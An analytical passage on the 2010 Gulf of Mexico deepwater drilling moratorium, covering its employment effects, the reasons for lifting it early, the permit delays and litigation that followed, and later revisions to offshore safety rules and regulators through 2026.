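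The grants are better evidence against mass layoffs on the rigs than against losses onshore. To get one, a deckhand or welder had to apply and connect his lost job to the moratorium. *Real-Time Economic Analysis and Policy Development* (Aldy 2011) cites, in a footnote on the low number of claims, a New Orleans newspaper article headlined "Offshore Workers Shun Aid from BP". If some eligible workers didn't apply, the 755 grants undercount the workers who were eligible.

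Unemployment insurance claims related to the moratorium were also low. Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas asked claimants whether the moratorium had caused their unemployment. By 13 September, 820 of the more than 300,000 current claims in the three states were attributed to it, including 734 in Louisiana. But self-employed people, who were among the workers most exposed to the halt, could not claim.

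### What happened to employment

The interagency report examined five parishes in southern Louisiana where much of the offshore industry is based: Iberia, Lafayette, Lafourche, St. Mary and Terrebonne. Employment there rose by 0.7% between April and July, the same as in the whole state. The unemployment rate rose by 0.9 percentage points, compared with 1.4 in Louisiana overall. These figures are less reliable than they look, because the Labor Department estimates most of the county-level numbers in that series.

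Aldy used better data, the monthly job counts that employers report for unemployment insurance. He compared employment changes in places affected by the spill and the moratorium with those in unaffected places, a method called difference-in-differences. If employment grew by 1% in the inland counties and 2% in the oil parishes, he would attribute the extra percentage point to the spill and the moratorium. He modelled the logarithm of each county's employment as the sum of a constant for that county, a constant for each month, and, for the five oil parishes from June to October 2010, an extra term that gives the estimated effect.

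His main comparison covers 139 coastal and 395 inland counties in the five Gulf states from January to October 2010. He found that employment in the oil parishes was 1.2% higher (95% confidence interval 0.4% to 2.0%) than the inland trend would predict, a difference of about 3,000 jobs. Average wages were about 2% higher. He then repeated the analysis with data from 2008 onwards, to allow for seasonal changes, and with counties outside the Gulf states as the comparison group.

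| Comparison group | Period | Employment in the oil parishes | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inland Gulf counties | 2010 | +1.2% | +2.0% |
| Inland Gulf counties | 2008–2010 | −0.2% (not significant) | +2.0% |
| Counties outside the Gulf states | 2010 | −0.5% (not significant) | +3.2% |
| Counties outside the Gulf states | 2008–2010 | −1.0% (not significant) | +2.5% |

The gain in jobs therefore depends on the comparison used, while the gain in wages appears in nearly all of Aldy's checks. The safest conclusion is that total employment in these parishes barely changed. The estimate of −0.2% has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points, so it is compatible with anything from roughly 4,600 fewer jobs to 3,500 more.

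Job losses as large as the main forecasts predicted would probably have been visible. Dismukes expected nearly three-quarters of Louisiana's losses to occur in these five parishes, which would be about 7,000 jobs, or 2.5% of employment there. Aldy estimated a gain of 6,400 to 20,000 jobs for the whole Louisiana coast, and every job-loss forecast published in 2010 lies outside his confidence intervals.

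### What the study cannot separate

Aldy's estimates combine the effects of the spill, the clean-up and the moratorium, whereas the forecasters had tried to estimate how many jobs the moratorium alone would eliminate. If the moratorium eliminated 8,000 jobs and the clean-up created 11,000, Aldy would find a gain of 3,000, and the forecast of 8,000 lost jobs would still be correct. His results show that the Louisiana coast avoided an economic disaster, but the moratorium could still have eliminated jobs.

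The clean-up was large enough to hide job losses from the moratorium. By 17 September, BP reported spending nearly $10 billion on it. The response employed almost 50,000 people at its height, and BP paid boat owners $1,200 to $3,000 a day for each vessel. In the 2010 data, employment fell by 2.7%, or about 50,000 jobs, on Florida's Gulf coast south and east of the Panhandle, which had little clean-up work and no drilling to halt. That estimate is smaller in some of the longer comparisons, but it suggests that fear of the oil could reduce employment on a tourist coast without the clean-up money. It also counts against Senator Landrieu's warning that the moratorium could eliminate more jobs than the spill.

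One way to isolate the moratorium's effect is to compare the oil parishes with the rest of the Louisiana coast, which had the spill and the clean-up but much less deepwater business. The oil parishes did better by 0.9 percentage points (about 2,600 jobs) in the 2010 data, but worse by 1.4 points (about 4,000 jobs) in the 2008–2010 data. Aldy calls the comparison inconclusive. He thinks it more likely that the clean-up was concentrated in the oil parishes and that the moratorium had little effect, as the few claims on BP's fund suggest. But if the oil parishes did get more clean-up work, they should have done clearly better than their neighbours in both sets of data. That they didn't would suggest the moratorium was holding them back.

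Besides helping to edit the Safety Report's summary, Aldy was Obama's special assistant for energy and environment in 2009 and 2010 and coordinated the administration's economic analysis of the spill. He described his role in his 2011 essay, but the acknowledgements in his 2014 study do not mention it. The study was also a working paper that had not been peer reviewed. However, he used public data that other economists can check, and he included the results that weaken his main finding.

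### Suppliers, small firms and the months after October

The companies that complained most about the moratorium were suppliers, and total employment in a parish is a poor measure of how they fared. So Aldy looked separately at "support activities for mining", the category that includes firms that drill wells for oil companies. In the 2010 data, employment in this industry fell by about 6% and wages by nearly 5% in the oil parishes. Both declines disappear in the 2008–2010 data. The industry lost 11% of its jobs on Alabama's coast in both sets of data, but its employment grew by 14% in Louisiana's other coastal parishes in the 2008–2010 data. Given these mixed results, a real loss among drilling firms is plausible, but its size is unknown.

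Aldy also could not estimate the moratorium's effect on the plaintiffs' own industry, water transportation, because only 20 of the 534 counties had usable data. The government withholds industry figures for many counties to protect the confidentiality of the firms in them. The best evidence on supply boats is still what the owners told the court and their investors, and those two accounts did not fully agree.

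Small firms probably suffered most. A large contractor could borrow or move its staff to other work, but a caterer or machine shop with one main customer often could not. The interagency report attributes most of the expected losses to such businesses, though it relies mainly on reasoning and their owners' testimony. Aldy's job counts can miss this kind of harm because they exclude business owners and the self-employed and don't capture cuts in workers' hours. But he found that the number of business establishments in the oil parishes rose by 1% to 4% in most of his comparisons, which makes a wave of closures unlikely.

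There is less evidence for the period after Salazar lifted the moratorium, when permits remained scarce. Aldy's employment data stop in October 2010, but his state sales tax figures run to June 2011. Over the 12 months to that June, revenue in the oil parishes rose by 11% from the year before, relative to inland parishes. That is hard to reconcile with a severe local slump in the winter of 2010–11. But the same 12 months include the last and busiest part of the clean-up, and sales could easily have risen in Lafayette or Houma while boats sat idle at Port Fourchon.

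## Why was the moratorium lifted seven weeks early?

Salazar said he lifted the moratorium on 12 October 2010 because new rules and better preparation had made deepwater drilling safe enough to resume. Interior had said since July that the halt might end early, and by the end of September it had finished most of the work it was waiting for. But Salazar also acted on the day briefs were due in a lawsuit and three weeks before the midterm elections, so he may have had other reasons to hurry.

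### The decision of 12 October

Michael Bromwich, the director of BOEMRE, gave Salazar his report on 1 October, 30 days before the deadline in the July directive. He had held eight public forums around the country on drilling safety, blowout containment and spill response. The report set out options for modifying or lifting the halt, and Bromwich recommended "Option 2", lifting it completely. Salazar agreed in a memorandum, the Department of the Interior's *Termination of the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities*.

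He cited progress on each of the three problems he had named in July. On safety, Interior had announced two rules on 30 September, one covering well design, drilling fluids and blowout preventers, and the other requiring companies to run safety management programmes. On containment, BP had agreed to share the equipment it developed during the spill, and the major oil companies had committed $1 billion to building a new system. On spill response, BP had contained its well on 15 July and permanently sealed it on 19 September, which freed ships and crews for another emergency.

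The halt ended immediately, but Salazar attached two conditions to new deepwater permits. Each operator had to show that it had enforceable written commitments that containment equipment would be available promptly after a blowout. The operator's chief executive also had to certify that the company complied with all regulations, including the new ones. According to the Department of the Interior's *Salazar* (2010), the press release announcing the decision, BOEMRE also intended to inspect each deepwater operation before drilling resumed, and to test its blowout preventer.

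The October conditions resembled an option Salazar had rejected in July, which was to let rigs leave the moratorium early if they met fixed criteria. An operator with sound equipment could now apply on its own record instead of waiting until Salazar was satisfied with the whole industry, as it had to under the moratorium.

Salazar did not mention jobs or the Gulf economy in the memorandum, although he had discussed both in July and they were the opponents' main argument. That argument may still have influenced him. OCSLA ties a suspension to the threat of harm, so he had a legal reason to cite only safety when he ended the halt.

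### How much time was cut

The moratorium was to run for 184 days, from the notice of 30 May to 30 November. It lasted 135 days:

30 May to 12 October = 135 days

12 October to 30 November = 49 days

135 ÷ 184 ≈ 73%

The 73% figure includes the 20 days between the injunction and the July directive, when companies were legally free to drill. Without them, the ban was in force for 115 days, or 62.5% of the planned time. The July directive alone ran for 92 of its 141 days. The 73% figure better measures how long the halt kept rigs from drilling, because no deepwater operator restarted during the 20-day gap.

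### Had the moratorium served its purpose?

In the July directive, Salazar had given several reasons for choosing 30 November. By 12 October, some of them no longer applied:

| Reason for waiting until 30 November | Position on 12 October |
|---|---|
| Bromwich's report, due by 31 October | Delivered on 1 October |
| Interim safety rules, due in late September | Announced on 30 September |
| Time for operators to meet the rules | Barely begun, but compliance was now a condition of drilling |
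| Containing or killing BP's well, expected by mid-August | Contained on 15 July, killed on 19 September |
| Advice from technical groups, due in late November | Not yet due |
| End of the hurricane season on 30 November | Seven weeks away |

The strongest argument for lifting the moratorium concerned spill response. Interior had feared a second blowout while the whole clean-up fleet was busy with the first, and that danger had largely passed. The rest of the hurricane season also mattered less because storms could no longer interrupt work on a leaking well, though they could still have hampered the response to a new spill. Salazar mentioned neither the hurricane season nor the technical groups when he lifted the moratorium.

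Containment was the least finished of the three. In July, Salazar had asked only for workable plans, and by that standard BP's offer and the $1 billion commitment were progress. But he admitted in October that government and industry "must do additional work", and BOEMRE was still setting up a mechanism to enforce the companies' commitments. Salazar made containment a condition for each permit rather than keeping the moratorium until the problem was solved.

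### An early end had been possible since July

When Salazar issued the July directive, the Department of the Interior announced that the halt would last until 30 November "or until such earlier time" as he found that drilling could proceed safely. Bromwich repeated the point at his New Orleans forum. According to *US Government May End Ban on Deep Water Drilling*, a post on a maritime forum, he said that the administration was considering ending the ban early and that the meetings were meant to develop a "level of comfort" with doing so.

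The signals became more specific in late September. Rascoe (2010) reported in *U.S. Government To Unveil New Drilling Rules By Thursday* that the new rules were one of Interior's conditions for ending the halt and that the department hoped to end it early. When Salazar announced the rules, Obama's spokesman, Robert Gibbs, said they moved the administration closer to lifting the ban, according to the Associated Press (2010).

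Given this record, it is hard to describe the October decision as a sudden retreat. But Salazar's power to lift the halt early doesn't explain why he used it. He wrote that power into the July directive after losing in court and while Gulf politicians were attacking him, so the provision may itself have been a response to pressure.

### Did Interior want to avoid another ruling?

Feldman heard Ensco's challenge to the July directive on 29 September but did not rule immediately, according to the Associated Press's *Company asks judge to overturn drilling moratorium* (2010). Legal Planet's *Recent offshore oil developments* (2010) reports that he promised a quick decision. Interior had good reason to expect another defeat, because on 1 September, in the Hornbeck case, Feldman had found "no substantial changes" between the two directives. JURIST's *US government lifts deepwater drilling moratorium*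 quotes this finding.

Salazar then lifted the halt "on the very date additional briefing to the Court was due", Feldman noted in a ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana. The government told him that day. The next day, the Justice Department asked him to dismiss some of Ensco's claims as moot, according to Fox News' *Judge asked to dismiss drilling moratorium claims*. Feldman did so three weeks later, according to JURIST's *Federal judge dismisses claims challenging drilling moratorium* (2010).

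Ensco's case was a real threat to Interior. On 19 October, Feldman ruled for the company on a separate claim, that Interior should have sought public comment before issuing the June safety notice. He also rejected the government's argument that Ensco could not sue because it was neither a leaseholder nor an operator. If he had then held that OCSLA did not allow the Secretary to suspend a whole class of wells, Interior would have found it harder to order a similar halt after another disaster.

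The moratorium itself was less at stake, since it had only two months left when Feldman heard the case and Interior could have appealed. The timing of the decision also fits Bromwich's review. *Salazar To Decide Future Of Drilling Ban After Report* (Thoms, 2010) cites court documents showing, the day before the hearing, that Salazar would decide soon but would wait for the report. Interior's lawyers had an obvious interest in telling a judge that he might not need to rule, but the report arrived three days later and recommended lifting the ban. The lawsuit may explain why Salazar acted on 12 October instead of a week or two later, but it is less convincing as the reason he ended the halt at all.

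### The elections and the hold on Lew

Bromwich's report was originally due two days before the midterm elections of 2 November, and the moratorium was to end four weeks after them. He finished the report a month early, which made it possible for Salazar to decide before the elections.

Many people concluded that the motive was political. Philip Radford, the director of Greenpeace USA, called the decision "pure politics of the most cynical kind", according to The Washington Times (2010). Gibbs replied that political pressure had nothing to do with it and that it was "part of the natural policy process". Neither statement is strong evidence of the motive, because Radford was inferring it from the date and Gibbs would have denied a political motive whether or not there was one.

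The administration had a political reason to lift the moratorium early. Daly (2010), in *Obama Administration Lifts Deepwater Drilling Ban*, described "heavy pressure from the oil industry and others in the Gulf Coast" and noted that Democrats faced widespread criticism for going too far in their economic policies, including the moratorium. According to the Deccan Herald, Representative Charlie Melancon, a Louisiana Democrat, called the end of the ban great news for the state's economy.

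Bromwich had given a different reason for moving quickly. He said he hoped to finish by 30 September and did not "want to extend the point where drilling can resume", according to a trade-press report reposted by Reef Relief Founders. His statement is consistent with concern for idle companies and their workers, but it does not rule out that he was also considering the election.

Landrieu's hold on Jacob Lew's nomination is a weaker explanation. She announced it on 23 September, when Bromwich's review was nearly complete. The Senate was away campaigning in October, so lifting the ban that month could not produce an immediate vote. Even after the ban was lifted, she kept the hold until 18 November, 12 days before the moratorium would have expired. The administration may have hoped that ending the ban early would satisfy her, but she had already objected to the shortage of permits too.

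Official documents and dates cannot show how much the elections or the lawsuit influenced Salazar. Even internal emails did not establish the editors' intentions in the dispute over the Safety Report, and the October memorandum gives only the reasons Salazar was prepared to defend in public. Events largely support those reasons, which are enough to explain why he ended the halt in the autumn, but he may still have chosen the exact date for political reasons.

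### Too soon or not enough

Salazar had predicted criticism from both sides. Peter Lehner, executive director of the Natural Resources Defense Council, called the decision "premature" in the group's *Feds Lift Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010). He thought the new rules were strong but might not be enough, because investigators had not yet established the cause of the blowout.

Salazar had no full answer to Lehner's argument. He wrote that the rules addressed the "suspected root causes" of the accident, and he expected to revise them as investigators learned more. In July, Bromwich had warned that nobody would have "a complete picture of the safety risks" until the investigations were finished, but Salazar had said at the time that he intended to wait only for preliminary results. The presidential commission's report was not due until after 30 November, so Lehner's argument called for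 extending the moratorium beyond its full term.

Inspecting every rig was a reasonable substitute for some of the missing knowledge. Tests can expose a faulty blowout preventer even if nobody knows why another one failed, but they offer less protection against a cause nobody has suspected yet.

Environmentalists had urged the administration to keep the ban and extend it to shallow water, according to Democracy Now!'s *US Lifts Deepwater Drilling Ban* (2010). The watchdog group Public Citizen called the decision "misguided and reckless" and said there was still no way to deal with a catastrophic deepwater blowout. That was an exaggeration, since BP had eventually stopped its own blowout, though it took 86 days. In *Interior Lifts Drilling Ban, Crosses Fingers*, Madia (2010) doubted that even the officials were confident they had done enough to prevent another spill.

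The industry complained that nothing had really changed. The head of Hornbeck's company told WBUR (2010) that lifting the ban might be "just a moot or perfunctory act" until companies knew what they had to do to get a permit. Jack Gerard, the president of the American Petroleum Institute, was pleased by the decision but warned that slow permits could create a "de facto moratorium". In a statement published in *Moratorium Lifted but Concerns Remain about De Facto Ban* (Green, 2010), he said such a moratorium would eliminate more than 175,000 American jobs a year. He gave no calculation for this figure, which was about 7.5 times the highest official estimate of job losses from the original moratorium (23,247, published by Interior in July).

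Salazar declared the Gulf "open for business", but Bromwich agreed with the industry that drilling would not resume quickly. He said it would "clearly not be tomorrow, and it is not going to be next week", and expected BOEMRE to approve some permits by the end of the year. He explained that companies needed time to apply the new rules and prepare their applications, and that his staff would then need time to review them (Zeitvogel, 2010, *US lifts Gulf of Mexico deepwater drilling ban*).

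### Did vested interests reverse it?

The companies and politicians who campaigned against the moratorium wanted it lifted in June. They won an injunction, but it restarted no wells, and the ban did not end until October. If their pressure was the only reason it ended early, it gained them 49 days, most of which they could not use because they still needed permits. The moratorium lasted nearly three quarters of its term and ended after Interior had issued its rules and BP had sealed its well, so "reversed" is a poor description of what happened.

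Opponents may still have shortened the moratorium by more than those 49 days, since it could have been extended. Salazar had reserved the power to extend the halt if investigators found serious new risks, and in October he still had neither a confirmed cause nor a finished containment system. A government under less pressure might have kept the ban until it had both. But nothing in his July or October memoranda shows that he planned to do so, and in July he had rejected an indefinite halt. The available evidence better supports the view that the moratorium was a temporary measure that ended somewhat early, possibly in part because of its opponents, than the view that they defeated it.

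## What limited deepwater drilling after the moratorium ended?

After Salazar lifted the moratorium on 12 October 2010, companies still needed permits under the new safety rules to resume deepwater drilling, and BOEMRE approved none until 28 February 2011. That 139-day wait was slightly longer than the 135-day moratorium. Some of the rules behind the delay are still in force, although later administrations have loosened parts of them, tightened them again and proposed to loosen them once more.

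### What a company had to prove

The June safety notice already required outside checks on each blowout preventer. According to Pearson and Shaw, it also required operators to have a way to work the preventer with a remotely operated vehicle if the rig lost control of it, and crews had to test this equipment before lowering the preventer to the seabed. If a crew used the blind shear rams in an emergency, the operator had to have the preventer physically inspected afterwards. Much of this work took up rig time, since a crew has to bring a seabed preventer to the surface to inspect it thoroughly.

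The interim drilling safety rule of 30 September turned some existing guidance into regulation, which became important when Feldman faulted the June notice for being issued without public comment. Companies that had designed wells before the spill now had to check those designs against the new rule and change them if necessary.

The chief executive's certificate of compliance probably caused little delay by itself because it required no new equipment, but it gave the chief executive a personal reason to make sure the staff had met every other requirement.

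Another notice, N06, required operators to estimate the worst spill a well could cause. The operator had to calculate how fast oil could flow, how long a blowout could last and how much oil would escape in total, and explain its assumptions. The duration depended largely on how quickly the company could hire a rig, move it to the site and drill a relief well. For example, if a well could release 50,000 barrels a day and a relief well would take 90 days, the worst case would be 4.5 million barrels at a constant flow. The operator also had to discuss whether the hole might "bridge over", meaning that loose rock would block it and stop the oil without intervention.

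N06 applied to exploration and production plans, which come before the drilling permit, so companies with plans from before the spill had to add what it required. On 3 January 2011, BOEMRE told 13 companies that they might be able to resume work on 16 interrupted wells without revising their plans for another environmental review, though they still had to meet the new safety rules.

### The containment system

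The hardest condition for companies to meet was proving that they could quickly contain a blowout on the seabed. The main equipment for this is a capping stack, a heavy set of valves that a ship lowers onto a leaking well. The crew then closes the valves to stop the oil, or can pipe it to ships if the pressure might rupture the well below.

The major oil companies had promised $1 billion for a new containment system, but the first permit relied on different equipment. Noble Energy, a Houston oil company, contracted with the Helix Well Containment Group, in which operators shared a capping stack. According to Drilling Contractor's *BOEMRE OKs first deepwater drilling permit since Macondo*, BOEMRE checked that the stack suited the well Noble wanted to drill. Meeting the containment condition therefore depended on the well's worst-case estimate, because a well with higher pressure or a faster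 flow needs more capable equipment.

Noble Energy described working for several months with other operators and service companies on containment, outside certification of well designs, and testing of blowout preventers. Until suitable containment equipment was available, an operator could not get a permit even if its rig had no faults. In that respect the containment requirement worked like the moratorium, but companies could end the wait themselves by building or hiring the equipment.

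### The "de facto moratorium"

On the day Salazar lifted the ban, Todd Hornbeck, the chief executive of Hornbeck Offshore, predicted a "de facto moratorium stage" until the government explained how it would issue permits. *Ban lifted; uncertainties still face Gulf* (Daly, 2010) quotes him as saying, "We're still in the dark." Governor Jindal also used the phrase "de facto moratorium" about shallow water, which the moratorium had never covered. He counted 12 new shallow-water permits since early June, or about three a month, compared with 10 to 14 a month before the moratorium. That was a fall of at least 70%.

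Other companies applied the phrase to the new rules themselves, according to the National Oil Spill Commission. These complaints needed different remedies. BOEMRE could have addressed Hornbeck's complaint by publishing clearer instructions, and extra staff might have cleared the shallow-water backlog. But the companies that objected to the rules wanted Interior to drop protections it had adopted because of the blowout.

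Interior denied deliberately delaying permits. Its lawyers told Feldman that the bureau's resources were strained and that reviews took longer under stricter regulation. Both points are plausible, since the bureau was writing the new rules and applying them for the first time. But they explain slow reviews better than the absence of any deepwater permits before the end of February.

In December 2010, twelve trade associations and business groups formed the Back to Work Coalition to press for faster approvals. Scott Angelle, who had led the chants at the Lafayette rally and now ran Louisiana's Department of Natural Resources, founded the coalition. The members included the American Petroleum Institute, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the vessel owners' association, so most of the summer's campaigners were still involved. They asked for clearer rules and more staff to work through the backlog.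 By the end of February, Angelle and the coalition had met Bromwich six times in five weeks.

The dispute also reached Congress, where Republicans had taken control of the House in January. At a hearing in March, Representative Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, said there was "only a Republican moratorium on the facts". In May, the House passed the Putting the Gulf of Mexico Back to Work Act, but the Senate did not. The bill would have given the Secretary 30 days, with short extensions, to decide on a drilling permit, and would have automatically approved any application left undecided after 60 days. Automatic approval went further than anything Feldman ordered, because it would have let a company drill an unreviewed well if the regulator fell behind.

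### Ensco's case for a deadline

Ensco, the drilling contractor that had sued over the July directive, later challenged the permit delays. It had not applied for any of the permits itself, but oil companies had named its rigs in their applications. While the rigs waited, customers paid Ensco reduced rates, and it had sent one rig to French Guiana.

In *Ensco Offshore Co. v. Salazar*, Feldman (2011) ordered BOEMRE on 17 February to approve or reject five applications from Cobalt and Nexen, two of Ensco's customers, within 30 days. He had denied the same request in January because he doubted that he could set a deadline and did not know what a reasonable one would be.

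The Administrative Procedure Act allows a court to compel a decision that an agency has "unreasonably delayed", but only if the agency has a duty to make it. OCSLA lets the Secretary choose whether to require drilling permits at all. Feldman held that once the Secretary did require them, he had to answer applications within a reasonable time. He took the figure of 30 days from a neighbouring part of OCSLA, which sets that limit for exploration plans. Nobody disputed that permits had taken about two weeks on average before the spill, and the five applications at issue had been delayed by at least four months, not counting the moratorium.

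Legal Planet's *Judge Feldman is still mad* (2011) points out that neither OCSLA nor Interior's regulations set a deadline for drilling permits. This is a good objection to the 30-day deadline. Congress set a time limit for exploration plans but none for permits in the next subsection, which suggests that it left the pace of permits to Interior. It is a weaker objection to Interior's duty to decide eventually. If Interior had no such duty, it could have kept a ban in place by leaving applications unanswered, without showing any threat of harm.

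Feldman also had to address a precedent in which an appeals court had refused to speed up one company's generic drug application because this would only delay its competitors. He thought the problem did not arise here. "Where there should be a queue, there is instead an untended pile," he wrote, and he concluded that BOEMRE seemed to have neglected the applications completely.

The dates Feldman gave for each application three months later, in his 10 May ruling in *Ensco Offshore Co. v. Salazar* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, 2011), don't support that conclusion. BOEMRE had returned all five applications to the companies for changes at least once before his February order. On the day of that order, Cobalt had both of its applications back and BOEMRE had Nexen's three. The government had therefore also exaggerated when it claimed that four of the five were not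 pending.

The same history lets us work out who had each of the six undecided applications, and for how long. The table covers each application from the end of the moratorium, or from the first filing after it, until BOEMRE's last recorded return of the application.

| Application | Days with BOEMRE | Days with the company |
|---|---|---|
| Cobalt, Green Canyon 814 | 29 | 93 |
| Cobalt, Garden Banks 959 | 89 | 31 |
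| Nexen, Green Canyon 504 | 72 | 61 |
| Nexen, Green Canyon 327 | 86 | 47 |
| Nexen, Green Canyon 872 | 72 | 64 |
| Noble, Green Canyon 723 | 38 | 84 |
| Total | 386 | 380 |

The companies therefore had the applications for about half of the time. They weren't necessarily responsible for half of the delay, because a company may have spent those weeks waiting for containment equipment or trying to find out what the bureau wanted. Cobalt swore that BOEMRE had not told it of any deficiencies. It said the bureau had only explained that one application would go to the end of the queue because Cobalt's contractor, Ensco, had sublet the idle rig for work in French Guiana.

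The Fifth Circuit suspended the February order while it considered the government's appeal, Courthouse News reported. Feldman nevertheless ruled for Ensco again on 10 May, this time without a trial because he found no material facts in dispute. By then, both sides were willing to let BOEMRE return an incomplete application within 30 days if it gave clear instructions, but Feldman refused because the applications had already gone back and forth too often. He gave the bureau 30 days to decide on the remaining six applications, according to Miller & Chevalier, Ensco's law firm.

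### The first permits

BOEMRE (2011) announced the first deepwater permit on 28 February, for Noble's well in Mississippi Canyon Block 519, about 70 miles south-east of Venice, Louisiana. Bromwich had expected some approvals by the end of 2010, so he was two months late. The date also puts the early end of the moratorium in perspective:

12 October to 28 February = 139 days

30 November to 28 February = 90 days

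The first permit came three months after the moratorium had been scheduled to end. Salazar's decision to lift the ban early may still have helped, because Noble applied on 15 October, three days after the ban ended, and might otherwise have applied weeks later.

Noble's permit allowed it to drill around the plugs it had set when the moratorium stopped its existing well in June, not to start a new well (Petroleum News, *BOEMRE approves GOM deepwater well*, 2011). The Los Angeles Times reported on 1 March that nobody had drilled a new deepwater well since the blowout (excerpted by the Society of Environmental Journalists, 2011).

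On 24 March, 163 days after the ban ended, BOEMRE (2011) approved its fifth deepwater permit, for a new Chevron well in 6,750 feet of water. It approved a sixth, for Statoil, the next day, and by 8 April it had approved operations on ten deepwater wells. The Chevron and Statoil permits were "revised" ones, which suggests the companies were updating earlier approvals rather than applying from scratch. The increase from zero to ten in under six weeks was a real recovery, but floating rigs had been drilling 33 wells when the moratorium began.

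Feldman wrote in May that the government had begun to issue permits "plainly because of this lawsuit". The timing partly supports him, since Noble's permit came 11 days after his February order. But the order did not cover Noble's application, and by 10 May BOEMRE had approved none of the five applications the order originally covered. If the bureau had been acting mainly to satisfy the judge, it would have started with those. The containment equipment better explains why approvals came in a cluster, although the lawsuit and pressure from Congress may have made officials work faster.

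House Republicans also overstated the February ruling. In *Federal Court Orders Obama Administration to Act on Stalled Deepwater Drilling Permits* (2011), the House Natural Resources Committee's Republicans announced that a court had "once again struck down" the de facto moratorium. Feldman had ordered decisions on five applications and left every safety requirement in place.

BP did not receive its first new permit until the autumn of 2011, after applying in January. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which had just taken over BOEMRE's safety work, said BP had met the same requirements as other companies and some voluntary standards.

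### Rigs and oil output

Only 5 of the Gulf's 46 deepwater rigs had left by September 2010, but rigs kept leaving after the moratorium ended. Feldman found in February 2011 that Ensco had been forced to move some of its rigs to other parts of the world. Rig owners could accept a few idle months if they knew the end date, but the permit delay had none, which made contracts abroad more attractive. Some of the harm that opponents had predicted from the moratorium is therefore better attributed to the months after it.

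Oil output from the federal waters of the Gulf was about 1.55 million barrels a day in 2010, according to official statistics. It fell to about 1.3 million in 2011 and stayed near that level in 2012. It was above its 2010 level by 2016 and reached about 1.9 million in 2019.

Gulf oil output fell by more than 200,000 barrels a day in 2011, while the government's forecasters had expected the moratorium to reduce it by around 80,000 that year. If they were right, the ban accounts for roughly a third of the drop. The permit delay must account for some of the rest, along with the normal decline of older wells, but the output figures cannot separate these causes. A well left undrilled in August because of the ban and one left undrilled in December for lack of a permit would both reduce output a year or more later.

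Oil prices were higher in 2011 than in 2010, so cheap oil does not explain the fall. When prices began to collapse in 2014, output kept rising for years because companies were finishing deepwater projects they had committed to when oil was expensive. Because these projects take so long to finish, the recovery in output also came too late to help the boat owners and caterers who had lost work in 2010 and 2011.

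The Gulf had about 3,600 structures in 2010, while Interior oversaw nearly 1,300 in all federal waters at the end of 2025. These counts are a misleading measure of deepwater activity because companies had removed many old platforms from shallow water, and a smaller number of large deepwater platforms produced more of the oil.

### The safety rules since 2010

On 29 April 2016, six years after the disaster, the Interior Department's Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) published the well control rule, Interior's most detailed attempt to fix the problems with blowout preventers. The rule consolidated and tightened the requirements for well-control equipment. It also covered well design, cementing, real-time well monitoring and seabed containment, and it adopted ten newer industry standards, according to Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program's *BSEE Blowout Preventer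 and Well Control Rule* (2026).

A year later, President Trump ordered Interior to reconsider the rule. BSEE published a looser version in May 2019, after reports that it had already granted 1,700 waivers from the original. The American Petroleum Institute welcomed the change, and its vice-president Erik Milito said the revision would "further manage risks and better protect workers", according to Offshore Engineer's *BSEE Revises Well Control Rule*. Environmental groups sued in June, arguing that BSEE had disregarded the evidence behind the 2016 rule and had not rationally connected the facts to its choice. Hornbeck had made the same kind of argument against the moratorium, since an agency has to give reasons for imposing a safety measure as well as for removing one.

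BSEE later said the 2019 revision left most of the 2016 rule unchanged, while the Interior Department under President Biden said it had "weakened certain safety provisions". Both descriptions can be true, since a few changes to a long rule can matter a great deal.

Biden's Interior Department restored some of the stricter terms in August 2023. According to Offshore's *New Final Well Control Rule takes effect in October*, the rule required, among other things, that remotely operated vehicles be able to open and close each shear ram. Operators had to report equipment failures to BSEE as well as to a designated third party, and start investigating them within 90 days. Failure reports address a problem Interior had faced in July 2010, when it knew that a very small number of companies made almost all the blowout preventers but could not tell how widespread faults in the equipment were.

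On 23 February, BSEE proposed loosening the rule again (Federal Register, 2026). Operators would have 120 days to start an investigation and would no longer send failure reports to BSEE if it had named a third party to collect them. They would also keep their outside inspectors' qualifications on file instead of submitting them with each application. BSEE argued that the changes would not reduce safety because it could still see the results and ask for the files.

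BSEE estimated that the proposal would save the industry $434,412 over ten years, which is less than an operator spent to run one deepwater rig for a day in 2010 (about $643,600). The changes are small compared with those of 2019, but the benefit is also small, so it is hard to see why the bureau should accept even a slight delay in learning about faults.

Interior has also proposed changing its 2016 rule for exploratory drilling in the Arctic, including the requirements for containment equipment and a rig ready to drill a relief well. Interior argues that the changes would give operators more flexibility and that it could still require additional safeguards, according to gCaptain's *Trump Administration Proposes Rolling Back Obama-Era Arctic Drilling Rules*. The proposal raises more serious questions than the reporting changes in the Gulf because help would take longer to reach a blowout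 in the Arctic.

The industry fought the 2010 safety management rule less than the others, probably in part because it had written the underlying standard itself. The rule requires each operator to maintain a written system for identifying hazards and managing risks, based on a standard from the American Petroleum Institute, and it gave companies a year to comply. The planned revision in BSEE (2025) would replace the third edition of that standard with the fourth, from 2019, and add rules on cybersecurity and audits.

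### The regulator, divided and reunited

Interior broke up MMS because the agency both collected revenue from offshore drilling and regulated it. In 2010 Interior moved revenue collection to a separate office. In 2011 it split the rest of the agency, by then called BOEMRE, into the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), which sold leases and reviewed plans, and BSEE, which inspected rigs and enforced the rules.

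Interior Secretary Doug Burgum reversed the second of these divisions on 10 July 2026, when he signed an order merging BOEM and BSEE into a new Marine Minerals Administration (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). Revenue collection stays separate, so the merger does not fully restore MMS. In the order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, Burgum argued that having two bureaus duplicated management and computer systems. He also wrote that reviews of the disaster had mainly blamed companies' operational failures, not the organisation of MMS.

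That last argument doesn't fully support his case, because even if BP and its contractors caused the blowout, a regulator under less pressure to promote drilling might have caught their mistakes. Burgum kept the existing regulations in force and told the new agency's director to establish clear internal lines of authority for safety enforcement. But inspectors and leasing officials now answer to the same director, who can change those lines of authority more easily than a Secretary could merge two bureaus.

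The National Ocean Industries Association, an offshore trade group, supported the merger. Its president is now Erik Milito, who had welcomed the 2019 rule on behalf of the American Petroleum Institute. He said in Rigzone's *DOI Plans to Merge BSEE, BOEM* that having two agencies administer the same law could cause "inconsistencies and delays". Northey and Stevenson's *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (2026) reports that leading Democrats in Congress asked for an investigation of the plan. Former investigators of the 2010 disaster warned that the plan could harm oversight.

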